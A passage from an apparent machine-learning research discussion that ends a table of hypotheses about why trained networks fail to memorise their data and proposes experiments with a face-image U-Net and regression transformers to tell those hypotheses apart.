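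|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising solutions are unstable | No change | Memorisation begins | Training leaves the solution |
| Memorising is too slow | Memorisation begins | Memorisation begins no sooner | Training stays |
| Another minimum blocks the way | No change | No change | Training stays |
| The network is too small | No change | No change | No such network exists |

Bonnaire and colleagues in effect ran the first test, and their networks began to memorise. Either slow memorisation or limited capacity could explain why the U-Net that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on 100,000 photographs of faces did not memorise them. Training the same U-Net for many more passes through the photographs would help to decide between these explanations.

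The last test would be the most useful for the regression transformers. Since the memorising predictor has a formula, one could train a transformer to copy its outputs on, say, 50,000 tasks, then switch to the ordinary training loss at a constant step size. If the transformer returned to ridge regression, the memorising solution would be unstable at that step size. If it kept memorising, a stable solution with lower loss would exist, and ordinary training would have missed it because it settled in another minimum or ended too soon. If the transformer could not learn to copy the predictor, the likely reason would be limited capacity, although training could also have got stuck.
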